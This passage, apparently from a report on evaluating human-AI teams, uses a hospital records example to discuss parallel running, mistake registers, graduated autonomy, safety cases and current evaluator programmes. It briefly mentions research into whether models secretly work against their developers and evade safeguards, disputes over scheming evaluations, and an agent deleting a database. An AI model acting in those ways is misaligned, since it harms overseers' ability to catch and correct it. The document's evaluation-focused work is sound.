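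The National Academies also asks for tests at or beyond the limits of what the AI can do. Some chains should therefore include records that the agents handle badly, such as scans of handwritten notes. One established measure is how long a person who has not been following the work takes to regain control. This is worth testing because the arrangement that does best on ordinary records could easily be the worst when someone suddenly has to take over.

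Everyone in these experiments knows that no patient depends on the outcome, and a few weeks of testing can't show how people behave after a year.

### Parallel running

A system that works in tests can still fail in practice. The National Academies describes an AI system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The researchers discovered the reasons only by going there.

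Parallel running is a cautious way to discover such surprises. The existing staff keep making the real decisions, while the hybrid team receives the same information at the same time and enters its decisions in a sealed copy of the records, where nobody acts on them. Ten projects of 50 hours each would take the team 500 hours.

Suppose the team and the existing staff disagree on 40 of the 1,000 decisions. Experts judge these 40 without knowing which side made which decision, and find the team wrong on 10 and the staff wrong on 30. The team then seems to be wrong on 1% of all decisions, compared with 3% for the staff.

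But both may be wrong on some of the 960 decisions where they agree, so the experts also need to check a random sample of those, using the old records. If three of 100 are wrong, about 29 of the 960 probably are, and the team's mistake rate is 3.9%. That estimate is rough because it depends on only three mistakes, but checking only the disagreements would have missed all of the mistakes on which both agreed. At 15 minutes a decision, judging all 140 takes 35 hours.

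In a long chain, unlike in separate decisions, the team's copy can gradually stop matching the world it is supposed to describe. If the team merges two records and the staff keep them apart, every later phone call, correction and failed import will reflect the staff's choice. The manager can reset the copy after each disagreement, but then she can't see how the team's mistakes spread. If the team and the staff disagree on 4% of decisions, she would reset it every 25 decisions on average. It seems best to reset the copy in half of the projects and let the other half continue without resets, at least until the mismatch makes the work meaningless.

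Some effects go unmeasured either way. If emails aren't delivered, the test can't show whether a confusing one would annoy ward staff, and a reviewer who knows that her approval changes nothing may give it too easily.

### Limited real use and a register of mistakes

In the last stage, the team's decisions take effect, but only where the hospital can undo most of them. The hospital might begin with the archived records of one department, keep the old system running and require a person's signature for every deletion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) compares such field tests to drug trials, which start small under close control and gradually expand.

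The hospital also needs a register of mistakes, near misses and harm. A near miss is a mistake that could have hurt someone but didn't, either by luck or because a person or program caught it. The National Academies recommends a register like this for every AI system, where users and supervisors record the system's errors and any unusual or unexpected behaviour.

Each entry should record when the mistake began and when somebody noticed it, to show how long it went unnoticed. It should also list the checks the mistake passed, to show whether they miss the same things. Other details to record are who or what made the mistake, how severe it was, whether anyone could reverse it, and the versions of the model and its tools. The hospital also has to count all the decisions the team made and all those that people reviewed, because it needs these totals to turn the entries into rates.

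The number of entries in the register can rise because the team makes more mistakes or because it catches more of them. If the number doubles from June to July and the catch rate for seeded mistakes also doubles, the team probably made about the same number of mistakes in both months. Because the register contains only what somebody noticed, experts should also redo 20 randomly chosen decisions per project, which takes five hours at 15 minutes each.

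As the record grows, the hospital will be tempted to drop some approvals, giving agents more freedom as they prove reliable. Casper and Mindermann call this approach graduated autonomy. The hospital should base the decision on what the agents proposed before review, because the record reflects the work of the agents and their reviewers together. If the agents get 1% of decisions wrong and a reviewer catches 40% of the mistakes, 0.6% of decisions are still wrong. Removing the reviewer because of this good result would raise the error rate by two thirds. The hospital also needs a rule for restoring approvals when results get worse. Amazon's cloud division, for example, proposes systems that automatically reduce an agent's autonomy after a security event.

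### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with its assumptions written out and evidence for each claim. AI developers have begun to write them about their models. For the invented team, it might contain these claims:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The team gets 1% of decisions wrong before review, no matter how far the project has progressed | Tasks cut to several lengths, parallel running |
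| 5% of mistakes are irreversible, and the reviewer misses 20% of those | Planted mistakes |
| The team repairs 30% of its other outstanding mistakes at each decision, however old they are | Planted mistakes |
| No other arrangement leaves fewer grave mistakes | Random assignment |
| These rates still hold on real records with the current model | Parallel running, the register |

If the claims are true, irreversible mistakes get past the reviewer in about 1% of projects. Reversible mistakes remain at the end of another 0.1%, provided the team finishes with ten rounds of checking. The hospital can therefore expect about one project in 90 to fail, and has to decide whether that is acceptable.

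The same results can support an argument against relying on the team. If the agents' hazard doubles after 40 decisions, the first claim is false and the estimate is too low. The hospital might still rely on the team for part of the work. For example, if the reviewer misses four in five irreversible mistakes, the hospital could leave every deletion to its staff and use the agents only to match fields.

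Direct observation does little to confirm the total failure rate of 1.1%, because ten parallel projects without a failure would be compatible with a rate of up to 26%. The 1.1% comes almost entirely from multiplying separate measurements, so it is only as reliable as the assumption that nothing links them.

The argument is weakest on mistakes that no check can notice. If one mistake in 20 is of this kind, and each one makes a project fail, the team will fail in about another 5% of projects, which is several times the original estimate. A tester can't find out how common these mistakes are by planting some, because she plants only what she can imagine, but she could by checking random decisions against the old records. If one mistake in 20 is of this kind, though, only one decision in 2,000 contains one. By the rule of three, experts would have to check about 6,000 decisions and find no such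 mistakes to rule out a higher rate, which would take 1,500 hours at 15 minutes per decision. A hospital with less time should state that this part of the argument is an assumption.

One poor source of evidence can also weaken an otherwise careful case. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI research and development, and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey on how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. The hospital would make a similar mistake if it asked reviewers how many errors they think they catch instead of testing how many they do catch.

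There is also no agreed standard for how much evidence each claim needs. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), a research agenda from the funder Schmidt Sciences, lists as open questions what would justify relying on an evaluation outside its test conditions and what would prove that reliance wrong. Until researchers answer these questions, two competent reviewers could read the same safety case and reach opposite decisions.

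### What existing programmes measure

Several public and private programmes cover parts of this work, but none measures how reliably a human-AI team completes a long chain of decisions.

| Programme | Agents alone or teams | Length of work |
|---|---|---|
| National Academies, 2022 | Teams | Sets none |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Mostly agents, with people as a safeguard | Sets none |
| NIST's work on agents | Agents, mainly their security | No common length |
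| UK AI Security Institute | Agents and models | Scenarios of several turns |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Models, safeguards and company practice | Months of access, but no set length of task |

The National Academies' list is the closest in subject. The Academies call for testbeds for studying people and AI together, agreed ways to measure trust and resilience, and tests with users before every software update that affects how they work with the system. They also propose a new kind of maintenance staff to watch for changes in the data and decide when to retrain a model. The list describes needs, reports no results, and predates today's agents.

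The ten principles in the Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents include human oversight, limited permissions and the ability to stop an agent. Another is that agents that are safe separately need to be tested together. The report lists research on how people use agents after release as a key priority, including when and how oversight changes, but it doesn't propose a particular study.

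NIST, the US standards institute, has worked on tests of whether attackers can hijack an agent, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In January 2026 it asked for public comments on agent security, some of which Casper and Mindermann summarise. Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, both named approval fatigue as a core weakness. OpenAI argued that incidents may result from the order and combination of an agent's tool calls even when no single call is at fault. Both points concern long chains, and the first also concerns human-AI teams, so the security work may yet lead to measurements of such teams.

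The UK AI Security Institute has used Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one AI agent builds realistic situations for another and language models score what happens. Petri finds behaviour that appears only after several turns, but it doesn't test whether a tired supervisor would have noticed that behaviour.

The embedded evaluators date from September 2026, when Anthropic promised outside experts employee-level access and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

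OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. The commentator Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that their access falls short of Altman's promise. Independence is also a concern at Anthropic, because its first named evaluator, Accenture, already runs a joint business group with it, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes.

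Evaluators such as METR and Apollo are unusually well placed to study hybrid teams, because research at the AI laboratories involves people and agents working through long series of dependent steps. They currently assess whether models and safeguards behave as intended, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise covers the capabilities and safeguards of frontier models. If the evaluators also recorded how often engineers catch agents' mistakes during internal use, they could produce the first figures on this from months of real work.

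### Disagreements over priorities

With limited money, researchers have to choose between controlled experiments and data from real use. The UK AI Security Institute argued for controlled experiments in a July 2025 report on tests of whether models secretly misbehave. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts that the institute criticised many of these tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions, and compared them to 1970s studies in which excited researchers overinterpreted chimpanzees' use of sign language. A striking case can still show what a model can do, as defenders of the tests reply, but a story about an agent deleting a database can't show how often a team would stop the deletion.

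Real use reveals behaviour that experimenters might not think to test. Casper and Mindermann cite Anthropic's data, in which experienced users approved agents' actions automatically more often than others did, but also interrupted the agents more often. An experiment that counted only approvals would have made these users look careless. However, such data can't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments. For a hospital judging one team, parallel running with planted mistakes is probably the best use of a small budget, because it combines real cases with known errors. A public funder should give more weight to randomised comparisons, which cost too much for one hospital but could help many.

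Common benchmarks are also disputed. A shared test lets buyers compare teams and splits the cost of an answer key among its users. But Casper and Mindermann report consistent gaps between agents' benchmark results and their reliability on real tasks, and warn that results may depend heavily on the tools, memory and settings around a model. Adding people would make results depend even more on the local setup, since each hospital has its own staff.

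Sharing the method instead of the tasks may be enough. Hospitals could agree on how to define a grave mistake, how old a planted mistake should be and how to report catch rates, and then test on their own records. The National Academies' idea of modular testbeds would help, because researchers could swap in a different dataset or decision-support system without rebuilding everything. Each hospital would still have to supply the 480 hours of expert time itself.

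Deciding how much to publish is harder. Zhao could compare repeated runs of the same task only because METR had published its results run by run. But patients' records have to stay private, and published tasks may end up in the training data of the next model, which could then pass them without being more reliable. Companies also protect their secrets. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol, and Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

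Much of this conflict is avoidable, because most reanalysis doesn't require the tasks themselves. Zhao mainly used how long each task takes a person, when each run started and whether it succeeded. A hospital could publish the same kind of information about its team, along with the type and age of each planted mistake, who caught it and which model was in use. It could keep the records and test questions private, and let an outside evaluator inspect a random sample to check the published results.
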